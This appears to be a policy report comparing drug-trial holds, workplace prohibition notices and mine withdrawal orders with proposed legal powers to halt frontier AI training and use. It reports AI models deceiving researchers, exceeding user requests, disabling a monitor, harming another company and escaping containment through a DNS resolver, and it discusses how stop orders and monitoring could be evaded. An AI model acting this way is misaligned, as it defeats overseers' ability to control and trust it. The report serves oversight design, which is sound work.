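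The available figures on clinical holds also mostly measure whether sponsors fixed the problem. In the 2013 figures, sponsors satisfied the FDA within a year for about half of the early holds. The rest are harder to interpret, because some sponsors were presumably still working on their answers and others had given up. A sponsor that gives up has obeyed the hold completely, and its trial won't hurt anybody. But if the drug would have worked, patients lose it, and a count of holds obeyed would record this as a success.

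Sponsors probably stop when the FDA orders them to, although no published compliance rate confirms this. Dosing patients during a hold is illegal and gains the sponsor very little, because the sponsor would later need the FDA to accept the results.

### What inspections do to injuries

Researchers can't easily test whether stop orders prevent injuries, because inspectors don't issue them at random. A site with an order is usually more dangerous than its neighbours, so it may go on having more accidents even if the order helped. It may also improve on its own, if the inspector arrived when conditions were at their worst. Choosing at random which dangerous machines to stop would solve the problem, but nobody could defend leaving the others running. So the best studies examine inspections, penalties and publicity instead.

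*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that California's safety agency had chosen at random for inspection with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Levine (2012) told a committee of Congress that the inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower costs for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays injured employees. The researchers found no effect on jobs, wages, sales or credit ratings.

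This is good evidence that inspections make work safer without ruining the firm. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of halting work, because most inspections don't lead to a stop, and a stop that lasted months could well have led to job losses.

The same researchers later studied a federal programme that sends OSHA inspectors to workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes the design. Each inspection prevented about 2.4 serious injuries over five years, again a fall of about 9%. The researchers also estimated that OSHA could have prevented more than twice as many injuries by choosing its targets better.

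Publicity can have a larger effect than inspection. In 2009 OSHA began issuing press releases about workplaces whose fines reached a certain level, $40,000 according to Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’*. A workplace fined $39,000 is probably much like one fined $41,000, except that only the second gets into the local news. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this cutoff to measure how the press releases affected other workplaces. Those workplaces complied better and had fewer injuries, and OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did. Johnson's evidence suggests employers mainly worried about how their own workers would react.

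Institute for Work & Health's *Inspections with penalties linked to lower injuries* (2015) describes a systematic review of 43 studies, selected from nearly 12,000 records. The review found strong evidence that inspections reduce injuries when they end in a citation or penalty, but the mere chance of being inspected did less. This seems to contradict the previous result, but the two can both hold if employers ignore a remote possibility and pay attention when a nearby company is in the newspaper.

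This is an argument for publishing AI stop orders along with the reasons for them. There are so few frontier developers that all of them would hear about a stop at one, but without the reason they would be worried and not know what to check. If the government explained that it halted a run because the model had disabled its monitor, other developers could check their own models for the same behavior.

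### Why most firms obey

Firms comply only partly because they fear the courts. Personnel Today's *Reputation and productivity drive safety* reports an old survey of 1,700 respondents, in which 82% believed they should follow safety rules to protect their reputation, while only 45% of organisations were more likely to take the regulator's advice because of its enforcement powers. Respondents may have preferred to give respectable reasons. But a separate study for HSE found that smaller firms didn't really calculate whether to comply. They changed when somebody, not necessarily an inspector, showed them face to face the gap between what they were doing and what they should be doing.

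Larger firms have more to lose by disobeying. A drug sponsor will need the FDA's approval to sell the drug it is testing, and probably its next drug too. Defying a hold would risk those approvals to save a few months on one trial. That risk may be the strongest incentive to obey in any of these systems, and it doesn't depend on the size of a fine.

Most employers don't need their safety inspector's approval for anything, but the inspector can come back. Workers can also report a restart, and they have the most reason to, since they work beside the machine. Managers can be prosecuted personally, though this doesn't happen often. HSE brought 29 cases against directors and senior managers in 2018–19 and won 23, according to the safety magazine SHP. Nine of those convicted received custodial sentences, some suspended.

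A frontier developer's incentives would be mixed. Its employees might report a secret restart, and it too would have later approvals to consider, because the Trump administration told the largest developers in August 2026 that the government would review their new models (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). But much more money is at stake than on a building site. In the earlier example of 100,000 chips, a halt costs $7.2 million a day. If a developer cared only about the chips and the fine, the FRONTIER Act's penalty of up to $10 million a day would deter secret training only if the chance of getting caught were above 72%. If the chance were lower, deterrence would depend on the prison terms.

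### Forty-eight orders at Upper Big Branch

In 2009, MSHA issued 515 citations and orders at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia, where an explosion killed 29 miners the next year. Forty-eight were withdrawal orders for serious violations that the operator, a subsidiary of Massey Energy, knew or should have known about. The mine's rate of such orders was nearly 19 times the national average.

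As far as the record shows, the withdrawal orders mostly achieved their immediate purpose. Miners left the affected area, the company fixed the particular violation, and the area reopened. Inspectors then found another violation elsewhere, and this cycle repeated without the mine ever staying safe.

Some of the fixes were also for show. When inspectors arrived, guards at the gate warned the crews underground, who then had time to tidy up. Giving such a warning is a crime under the Mine Act. Managers also kept two sets of records and left hazards out of the set that inspectors saw. MSHA concluded that burning methane had set off coal dust, which the company had allowed to build up through much of the mine.

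Congress wrote section 104(e) of the Mine Act, on patterns of violations, for mines like this one. But in more than 30 years MSHA had never put a mine fully under that regime. In 2009 a computer error left Upper Big Branch off the agency's list of mines for a possible warning. Operators could also delay the process by contesting their penalties, because MSHA counted only final violations.

Individual punishments came late and were fairly light for the men at the top. The mine's security chief got three years in prison for lying to investigators and trying to destroy documents. In 2015 a jury convicted Don Blankenship, Massey's chief executive, of conspiring to break safety standards. The offence was only a misdemeanour, and the judge gave him the maximum sentence of one year.

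Inspectors could return whenever they liked, and often did. Workers could have reported more, but many were afraid of losing their jobs. So frequent visits and the power to stop work weren't enough at a company that treated each order as a separate cost of production.

OpenAI acted far less cynically before the Hugging Face breach, but its fixes did not ensure safety either. The company patched the weaknesses it knew about and then restarted its hacking tests. An AI regulator who lifted a stop as soon as the developer had patched the known fault would make the same mistake. The regulator should also track each company's stops, and a third stop for a similar reason should lead to a review of how the company trains and tests all its models.

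### Clinics that never asked permission

In 2015 three women with failing eyesight went to a stem-cell clinic in Florida, which took cells from their fat and injected them into both eyes. All three suffered severe vision loss. The clinic did not have FDA permission to sell such treatments. Many similar clinics offered injections of patients' own cells for conditions from sore knees to Parkinson's disease, usually for thousands of dollars and with little evidence that the injections worked.

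The FDA couldn't use a clinical hold here because most of the clinics hadn't applied to run a trial. They argued that a patient's own cells weren't a drug, or that the treatment was just surgery. So the agency had to warn them and then sue, much as OSHA does with an employer that refuses to comply.

The government sent the Florida company a warning letter in August 2017, sued in May 2018 and won in June 2019. It also sued a group of clinics in California in May 2018, but lost at trial in 2022 and won on appeal only in September 2024. For most of those six years, the clinics had no final ruling against them.

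In 2017 the agency also announced that it would mostly hold off enforcement while clinics worked out whether they needed its approval, and it extended that period until May 2021. The industry grew in the meantime. The bioethicist Leigh Turner and the biologist Paul Knoepfler counted 351 American businesses selling such treatments at 570 clinics in 2016, and Turner counted 1,480 businesses and 2,754 clinics in 2021. The later search may have been more thorough, but that can hardly explain all of the increase.

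A drug sponsor obeys the FDA because it will want something from the agency later. The clinics already had paying customers and wanted only to be left alone. A frontier developer that sells to the government looks more like the sponsor, while one that has never registered with anyone looks more like a clinic. A stop power that works only through the registration system wouldn't reach an unregistered developer quickly.

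### When an official only asks

Officials often ask a firm to stop instead of ordering it to. The US biotech company Sarepta sells Elevidys, an approved gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease that mostly affects boys. By July 2025, two teenage patients who could no longer walk had died of liver failure after treatment, and Sarepta had stopped supplying Elevidys to patients who couldn't walk. News then emerged that a man had died in a trial of a related Sarepta therapy.

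On 18 July the FDA put the related trials on clinical hold and asked Sarepta to stop all shipments of Elevidys. Sarepta had to obey the hold, but it refused the request, arguing that it had seen no new danger in patients who could still walk. Its shares lost more than a third of their value that day. On 21 July it agreed to pause shipments, saying it needed a good working relationship with the FDA. A week later the agency let it resume shipments for patients who could walk.

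The request took three days longer than an order would have. It worked because the FDA could have moved to suspend the product's licence, and because it controlled the rest of Sarepta's research, which by then included the trials on hold.

Similar leverage seems to have worked on OpenAI. Chief executive Sam Altman told staff in 2026 that the company would first release GPT 5.6 only to a small group of partners because the federal government had asked it to, according to The Information. He reportedly called this the best path to a wide release as soon as possible. OpenAI delayed part of the release to protect the rest, much as a drug company would.

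The dispute over cryptography is less clear. In early December 2026 the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) says any further work was to stay within a small team coordinating closely with the agency. Officials feared that the labs' unpublished results would let somebody break the encryption that protects the internet sooner. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that they also feared China might steal the work, and that it was unclear whether all the labs had paused.

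Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) did not announce a pause in their joint statement of 5 December. The companies confirmed that they had found mathematical weaknesses in some widely used cryptography and had told the government. They had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and decided not to publish their methods. But they defended the testing as best practice, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research wouldn't keep adversaries from making the same discoveries.

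The two companies seem to have accepted the request for secrecy but not the request to pause, though they may instead have paused quietly and not wanted to admit it. Three days later the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). If the agency disputes the request and the companies don't describe it, outsiders can't tell whether the companies obeyed.

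A formal order would at least have specified which research had to stop and for how long. The secrecy may extend beyond this case. VandeHei also reported that the administration had privately rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. The labs may well be obeying most of these requests. But unlike British notices, the requests aren't listed in a public register, so researchers can't study them and competitors can't learn from them.

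### A model that OpenAI shelved itself

Sometimes a firm stops before anyone asks. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and expected it to be much better at working without human help. On 28 September the company confirmed that it wouldn't release the model. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what users had asked without checking back. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, also describes attempts to deceive OpenAI's own researchers.

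This was a real loss for OpenAI, and a regulator would have struggled to act as early, because the evidence came from the company's internal tests. Most of the proposed emergency powers probably wouldn't apply either, because a deceptive model that hasn't hurt anyone is some way from posing an imminent risk of 50 deaths.

But the decision was about release. Jain said that OpenAI wanted development to be safe inside the company too, but keeping a model from customers doesn't by itself stop employees from using it or training the next model with its help. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so it may have fixed the problem in under two months. An outside inspector would want to see how, because OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and decided when a model had passed.

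## What stopping a training run involves

OpenAI halted training of its most capable models twice in 2026 without an order from any official, first after the Hugging Face breach in July and again in September, when another model got onto the internet. Each time it had to decide which work to stop, what could continue and when to restart. An official drafting a stop order would have to make the same decisions.

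### A large first run

In its first training run, a model learns from a huge body of text and other data. Many chips each process a share of the data, and they keep exchanging results to update the model's weights together. OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips to train GPT-6 Astra, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

Stopping a run like this is technically easy. An engineer ends the job, and the chips go idle. The developer still has the chips, data, code, staff and latest checkpoint.

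Developers also have a lot of practice at restarting runs. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, faults and maintenance interrupted the run 466 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. The run still made progress more than 90% of the time. If a developer saves a checkpoint every half hour, a sudden stop loses 15 minutes of work on average, and a stop order could let the developer save a final checkpoint first. Stopping a run for a few hours to examine the model would therefore be a minor setback.

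The checkpoint is also a usable model. Suppose an official halts a planned run of 4 × 10^26 operations halfway through. The checkpoint has already been trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the FRONTIER Act's threshold. It would probably be somewhat worse than a model whose run was planned for that length, because developers usually end a run with a phase of smaller adjustments, which the halted run would have missed. But the developer could still fine-tune it and use it.

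A partly trained model might also be less safe than the finished one. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October 2026, warns that models in development may not have completed their safety and alignment training. An official who stops a run because the model looks dangerous could leave the developer with a capable model that has had little of the training meant to make it safe.

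### Later training by trial and reward

In reinforcement learning, the model acts while it trains. It may write and run code or use other software, so a run can do harm outside the company before training ends. Stopping the run also stops those actions.

After the July breach, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever the models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then checked each workload before letting it resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company meant to release. The company's largest planned run of this kind was still on hold when it published the account on 18 August. Smaller training runs and tests continued, as did work on customer products, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused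 AI training for two weeks* (2026).

The new controls failed within five weeks. On 20 September, a model working on an information-search task found that it could send questions to a public chatbot through a DNS resolver, which translates web addresses into numerical ones. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

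A stop order may take legal effect the moment it arrives, but the run can't stop faster than the developer's equipment allows. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to maintain a working ability to shut down, but the July text from the U.S. House doesn't expressly require them to practise using it. The September failure is a good reason to add regular drills.

The bill gives no power over training, but an order to stop a model's outputs might still halt a reinforcement learning run, because the run can't continue without them. Such an order wouldn't affect a first run.

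OpenAI decided not to resume training the model that had escaped, and planned a new run with further alignment improvements. That seems wise, because a checkpoint preserves whatever the model has learned, including any habit that led to the stop. A developer can return to a checkpoint from before the habit appeared only if it knows when that was. A stop order should therefore specify which checkpoints the developer may resume from.

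OpenAI restarted reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October, eleven days after the escape, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research, another group that evaluates AI safety, announced they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. An official would probably have wanted them to review the system before the restart.

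### Small experiments

Researchers usually try a new training method on a small model first. Such an experiment may take only hours, so stopping it loses very little work, and the researcher can start again.

These experiments matter more than their size suggests. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of those innovations with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, a common AI chip, or about 10^21 operations in total. The FRONTIER Act's computing threshold for a frontier model is 100,000 times as high.

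An order against large runs would still allow this work. It would slow the developer down, because many ideas that work in a small model fail in a large one, and the developer couldn't find out which. But once the order was lifted, the developer could restart the large run with a list of improvements to try.

### Internal use and theft

To stop internal use, a developer has to stop inference, which means running a model to produce outputs. Resuming inference is even quicker than resuming training, since the developer only has to load the weights onto chips.

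The September pause covered internal use as well as training. An OpenAI manager announced that "all inference for our most capable models" had stopped, as Kahn reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026). But TechSpot described the pause as covering those models only when they ran with tools. A stop order would have to specify whether it covers models running without tools, because they can still write code for an employee to run.

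An order that stops only training could increase internal use of the model, because it frees the chips. Running a model takes about a third as many operations per token (a word or fragment of a word) as training it. If the halted run was processing 150 billion tokens a day, the same chips could in theory process 450 billion a day by running the model as trained so far. Generating text is much less efficient than that, but even a tenth of that rate would be enough for about 11,000 AI agents working around the clock, if each produces 4 million tokens a day. If the danger is that the model attacks other companies' computers, the order would have increased that danger.

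Someone could also steal the model after training stops. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. A thief wouldn't need the developer's 100,000 chips to run it.

The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from a developer's "storage" of a model, but the Secretary can suspend or restrict only development, deployment and internal use. The Secretary could make better security a condition of continuing any of those, but if the order stopped all of them, it isn't clear what would oblige the developer to guard the checkpoint. After an order, the AI Kill Switch Act would require a company to preserve the model's weights and records of what it did. Investigators need both, but the bill doesn't say how securely the company must keep them.

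Ordering the developer to delete the weights would prevent theft, but no appeal could reverse the deletion. A better order would require the developer to encrypt the checkpoint, store it offline and give an outside body one of the two keys needed to open it.

### Release, and the people who depend on it

If a released model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can cut off access within minutes and restore it just as fast. The harm falls on users, who may have had no warning.

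The FDA can let patients stay on a drug during a hold if stopping would be worse for them. The AI Kill Switch Act suggests going back to the previous version of a model, an option rarely available in drug trials. When writing the shutdown rules, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and whether to require companies to be able to move dependent operations to a backup or an older model. After an order, the company would have to tell users about it as far as practicable.

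For most people an older model would be enough. A hospital that uses AI to summarize notes would get slightly worse summaries for a few weeks. Switching would be harder for a business that has tested its software with one particular model, or for someone who relies on a model because of a disability and is used to how it works.

An exception for these users needs more care than the FDA's. A patient who stays on a drug mostly risks their own health, while a user who keeps a model with broken safeguards may endanger strangers. So the exception should depend on both what the user can do with the model and how much they need it. For instance, the developer might keep the model running for them without internet access.

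In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, the lawyer Nikki Bhargava says that some companies are already asking AI suppliers, before any law requires it, for contract terms that let them stop a system that misbehaves. She expects some opposition to the bill because shutdown functions are costly to build and existing products may lack them.

No order can recall weights that a developer has published. Anyone who has downloaded them can run the model, copy it or train away its safeguards. An official could make the developer take down its download page, which would slow the spread a little. But the FRONTIER Act binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them, so it doesn't cover a stranger who has downloaded a copy.

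### Modified and derived models

If an order named only one set of weights, a developer could change them slightly and carry on. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order therefore also applies to any model that anyone makes by modifying the weights, whether through further training, merging with another model or compression, unless the order provides otherwise.

It also applies to a model developed after the order whose training relies "in substantial part" on the stopped model's outputs, weights or internal workings. This is aimed at distillation, in which a developer trains a new model to imitate an old one. The bill doesn't define "substantial", so lawyers could argue at length about whether a new model is covered if a tenth of its training data came from the stopped one.

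The text from the U.S. House of Representatives leaves some other openings:

- An earlier checkpoint isn't a modification of the model in the order, because the developer made it first. The developer could claim a right to resume from last week's copy.
- The rule on imitation covers only models developed after the order arrives, so it misses a copy that the developer distilled the week before.
- If the stopped model wrote the code for training its successor, the successor hasn't obviously trained on its outputs.

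The Secretary could deal with the old checkpoints and earlier copies by naming them in the order. That requires knowing they exist, so an order should first require the developer to list every checkpoint and every model descended from the one in question. Help with research is harder to deal with.

### Partial halts

The FDA often uses a partial hold when a full one would stop too much, and most of OpenAI's August measures were also partial. An official could choose among several kinds of partial hold for AI.

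| Order | What can continue | How a developer might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| A cap on computing power | Small experiments and minor fixes | Splitting a large run into small ones |
| No reinforcement learning with tools | The first run, and training on fixed examples | Training on recordings of another model using tools |
| No internet access | Training and testing offline | Overlooking a connection, as in September |
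| Safety testing only | Approved tests on a model whose weights don't change | Describing ordinary research as safety work |

A cap has to count computing power across runs. If each run may use 10^25 operations, a developer could do ten in a row, each starting from the previous run's checkpoint, and use 10^26 in total. A better cap would limit the total computing power used after the order to train any model descended from the stopped one.

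Chips might one day enforce such a cap. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a separate processor that would block any operation taking a training run past its limit. It could also halt training until the model passed a required test. The proposal would be useful mainly for future chips, and a regulator who needs to stop a run now has to rely on the developer's own controls.

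Allowing only safety testing is the closest equivalent of the mine rule that lets people into a closed area to remove the hazard. OpenAI did something similar in August, when it moved safety and alignment work into its more secure systems first. But a mine crew can usually fit a guard to a conveyor while the belt is off, whereas repairing a model often means training it. If a model deceives its developer, tests can show how often, but fixing the fault requires changing the weights or replacing the model.

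So the exemption would need two stages. In the first, named staff could run specified tests offline, without changing the weights. In the second, once they could explain the fault, they could propose a repair, and the official could allow enough computing power to try it. This would also make it harder to present ordinary research as safety work, because the developer would have to say in advance what each piece of training was meant to fix.

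### Checking that a developer has stopped

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company would have to confirm that it had carried out an order, and the government would then have to verify this through an audit, an inspection, data from the company's systems or some other forensic review. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act punishes a developer that breaks an order but includes no step for confirming or verifying compliance.

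Power records are a good first check on whether a large training run has stopped, because a data centre's electricity use normally falls when one does. If electricity use stays high, the developer might be training in secret or just using the chips to serve customers. Network traffic can help tell these apart, because chips in a large training run constantly exchange updates, while copies of a finished model can mostly work separately. Reinforcement learning is harder to classify because it involves both training a model and running copies of it.

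Most research on stopping a training run comes from people planning for international agreements between governments that don't trust each other. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes compute accounting, in which a data centre keeps a register of its work and shows that enough of its chip-hours went to something other than a large training run. Inspectors can then repeat some of the work in a data centre that both sides trust, to check that it happened. The operator could also divide its chips into small groups, with connections between them too slow for the groups to train a model together.

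The accounts have to be nearly complete. In 45 days, 100,000 chips provide 108 million chip-hours. If the register accounts for 95% of them, 5.4 million are unexplained. At 10^15 operations a second per chip, that is enough for about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. To be sure that the developer hadn't secretly used even 10^24 operations, an inspector would need an explanation for more than 99.7% of the chip-hours.

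If the developer rents its chips, the cloud provider could supply some of the evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that providers could classify customers' work as training or other work. A provider has less reason than the developer to hide a run, although it earns money from the run. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provider that knew about an order and kept supplying chips for the banned run could probably be liable too.

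Records can't show everything, so an official would also want people on site. American nuclear power plants have had full-time resident inspectors since 1978, and Scher suggests similar auditors for AI companies. Lorica reports in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026) that Anthropic has already given METR's researchers access like that of employees. A resident evaluator could see which jobs were running and ask the engineers about them.

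Staff could also report violations. Scher would have at least five employees from different parts of a company regularly sign statements that it was doing no banned research. He points to the US financial regulator, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects. If a developer trained in secret for 30 days and paid the FRONTIER Act's maximum penalty of $10 million a day, the person who reported it would receive $30–90 million under the same scheme, which might tempt even an employee with valuable shares.

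The biggest gap in the research concerns chips that officials don't know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that inspectors could control a known facility, if necessary by cutting its power, but that smaller hidden facilities are much harder to find. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. The research organization Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but had located the facilities for only 15% of them. It was looking only for large sites, so a government could surely do better.

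This is a smaller problem for a stop order than for a treaty, because the official already knows which developer to watch and probably where its largest run is. But an order could lead the developer to move the work to rented chips abroad, and small experiments could continue almost anywhere. Scher lists 28 ways to check limits on AI research but warns that some aren't ready to use. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only technical feasibility, not legal or commercial obstacles.

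### When AI systems do much of the research

Suppose an official halts a large training run for 45 days just after it begins. During the halt, the developer's AI agents keep testing ideas on a few chips, rewriting the training code and preparing better data. By the end, they can train the same model with 30% less computing power. The run now takes 84 days instead of 120, so the halt delays the model by only nine days.

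That might be fine if the official wanted to fix a specific fault. If the aim was to give people time to understand the model before the developer built a better one, the order has mostly failed. An order with that aim would have to cover research as well as training.

Without a clear definition, it is hard to say what such an order would forbid. Lorica, who is generally cautious about new regulation, asks whether a ban on AI improving itself would apply to a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, or to one that runs experiments and picks the best results. A limit on the share of research that AI does would be even worse, because nobody could reliably measure that share when people and agents edit the same code.

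An order could instead list actions that a particular model may not take, such as starting a training run, changing training code or choosing the next experiment. These actions normally leave a record in the developer's systems, so an evaluator could check whether the model had taken any of them. A determined employee could still get around the order by asking the model for advice and entering the changes by hand.

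Limiting the chip-hours for all experiments would avoid that problem, because the official wouldn't need to know whether a person or a machine had the idea for an experiment. But it would also delay researchers who had nothing to do with the danger. That is probably acceptable for a short halt, and the official could exempt particular projects during a long one.

AI systems that do research are in some ways easier to supervise than human researchers. Scher points out that AI systems are easy to copy and harder to detect than people, but that monitoring them closely raises fewer legal and moral objections. A developer could keep everything its agents write, and another AI system could search those records for banned research. The monitoring system would have to be hard to fool, and inspectors would have to make sure the developer hadn't switched it off.

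Lorica thinks it is more practical to require developers to evaluate an internal model before they use it to build its successor, though he doubts that a developer's own assessment would be enough. If an outside body had to approve each model for that work, an official could stop AI-driven research by withdrawing approval. The developer's staff could then carry on with an older model.

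## Where the comparison fails

Anyone who wants officials to be able to halt AI because they can already halt drug trials and dangerous work is arguing from analogy. The argument has three premises:

1. Stop orders work acceptably in drug trials and workplaces, on evidence well short of proof.
2. They work because certain conditions hold there, such as the regulator having access to the firm's data.
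3. AI development meets those conditions, or a law could make it meet them.

If all three are true, a similar power should work for AI.

Stop orders seem to work acceptably in drug trials and workplaces. Officials issue hundreds of clinical holds and more than a thousand prohibition notices a year, most firms appear to obey, and companies still develop drugs and put up buildings. There is less evidence that the stops themselves, rather than inspections and fines, prevent injuries.

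It is harder to say why they work. These six conditions plausibly help:

| Condition | Drug trials | British workplaces | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator can get the firm's data | Yes, before the trial | Yes, by visiting | Mostly what the developer chooses to share |
| Experts agree on the signs of danger | Mostly | Mostly | On a few |
| The firm will need the regulator's consent later | Yes | Rarely | Informally |
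| The danger stays in one place | Usually | Usually | Until the model gets out |
| A stop works even if rivals continue | Yes | Yes | For some dangers |
| The regulator has the expertise | Yes | Yes | In small teams |

Most British employers seem to obey stop orders even though they rarely need an inspector's consent. So if AI doesn't meet one of these conditions, the comparison fails only if nothing else can serve the same purpose.

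Most people who have compared AI with drugs were arguing about approval, a system in which a firm can't sell a product, or sometimes even develop it, until a regulator agrees. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carson Ezell and Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, concluded that approval, applied simplistically, would suit frontier AI badly. The product is hard to define, nobody can put probabilities on many of the harms, the danger can spread, and many parties contribute to a finished system. They didn't reject approval outright, and thought regulators could learn from other AI rules and from better tests.

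Salvador (2024) was more hopeful in *Certified Safe*, where he pointed out that there are few frontier models to regulate, that developers build them in similar stages, and that approval would make companies share what they know. The power to stop training is less ambitious than approval, but most of Carpenter and Ezell's doubts apply to it too.

### Getting the data

The FDA receives a sponsor's data before anybody takes the drug, and a mine inspector can enter the mine. An official overseeing AI has no such access by default. Even METR, which Anthropic invited in, could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative.

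Congress could fix much of this by requiring developers to file their plans. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes doing this in steps. Companies would first notify the government of planned frontier training runs, later submit a risk assessment for each one, and perhaps eventually need approval, as rocket launches and some dangerous biology experiments already do. Developers already plan and check these runs at length, so they should have many of the documents.

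Filing requirements also make enforcement easier. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry's power, gathered experts on the FDA to discuss what AI regulators could copy. Its paper *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation* concludes that documentation rules would provide "legal hooks" for later action. An official who can't prove that a model is dangerous may still be able to prove that its developer filed a false report.

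A filing rule is no use, however, if the information doesn't exist. OpenAI's staff had logs of what their agents were doing in early July and still didn't understand them. Drug companies also once knew very little about their products. In 1937 the American company Massengill tested a new liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, only for flavour, appearance and fragrance. The solvent was a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to produce evidence of safety before selling a drug. Law could fix a lack of information in this way, as long as somebody knows how to run the tests it requires.

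### Agreeing on the signs of danger

Doctors running a drug trial watch for patients whose liver enzymes rise to three times the normal limit and whose bilirubin, a waste product that the liver should clear, rises to twice its normal limit, with no other explanation. Roughly one in ten such patients dies or needs a transplant. So if a drug has this effect on one patient in 1,000, the FDA can expect it to cause liver failure in about one in 10,000, and it can step in before anybody has died.

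AI also has warning signs. Models have broken out of test environments, deceived their developers and attacked other companies. But nobody knows how often a model that does these things goes on to cause a catastrophe, because none has yet. One expert might put the odds at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in a million, and neither has data that would change the other's mind. Weak safety tests add to the uncertainty, but even a perfect test for deception wouldn't show how often deceptive models cause catastrophes.

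A supporter of a stop power could reply that lawmakers can set a limit without knowing exactly where the danger starts. American coal mines must clear people from a working area when methane reaches 1.5% of the air, although methane explodes only at about 5%. Similarly, Congress could require any model that disables its monitoring to be stopped. The AI Kill Switch Act takes roughly this approach.

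The mining rule works well because chemists measured the methane concentration at which air becomes explosive, about 5%. Lawmakers setting a limit for AI training would have to guess whether it was slightly below the dangerous level, far below it or above it. A law can set a trigger, but only research or bad experience will show what reaching it predicts.

The FDA also weighs a drug's risks against its possible benefits, so it tolerates side effects in a cancer trial that it would never accept in a headache pill trial. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA model* criticizes AI policy for concentrating on risk and giving too little attention to whether the systems work. An official who doesn't know what a model is good for can't tell whether its risks are reasonable. This problem is easier to fix, since a law could require developers to submit evidence of both benefits and risks.

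### Needing the regulator later

Drug companies obey the FDA largely because they will need its approval later. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that AI companies lack this motivation and that rich technology firms often treat fines as "a budget line".

A licence to release models, like the one in the MONITOR Act, would supply some of the motivation. But a developer can use an unreleased model to write code or help build its successor as soon as its training ends, whereas an unapproved drug earns its maker nothing. The more useful models become inside the company, the less a developer loses by waiting for permission to release them. Salvador lists this kind of unsanctioned use first among his five obstacles to approval. He would therefore require authorization before training as well as before release, so that a developer who defied the regulator could lose its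 next training run.

A law could meet this condition by requiring a licence for every large training run. But the government would then have to decide on each run before it started, which is a much bigger step than most supporters of a stop power have in mind.

AI Now Institute's *Why an independent agency and why the FDA* quotes Markus Anderljung and colleagues, who suggest requiring a licence to deploy a frontier model widely and potentially to develop one, and Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, who reject an "FDA for Algorithms". Critics of licensing commonly worry that only large firms can afford the paperwork. That is a good objection to licensing AI in general but a weak one at the frontier. At $3 an hour for each chip, a training run at the FRONTIER Act's threshold would cost about $83 million, so $2 million of paperwork would add 2.4%.

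The leverage itself is more worrying, because a government could use it to make an AI developer do things unrelated to safety.

### Keeping the danger in one place

A Phase 1 drug trial usually has between 20 and 80 participants, all known to the doctors by name, and an unguarded conveyor can only hurt people who go near it. In July 2026, by contrast, agents running inside OpenAI harmed a different company.

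Even Elixir Sulfanilamide, the poisonous medicine sold in 1937, was easier to contain than an AI model that has escaped its developer's control. The FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists, and they recovered the 234 gallons that remained. Until they found a bottle, it could do more harm only if somebody drank from it. A model's weights can be copied without limit, and no order will retrieve the copies that strangers have downloaded.

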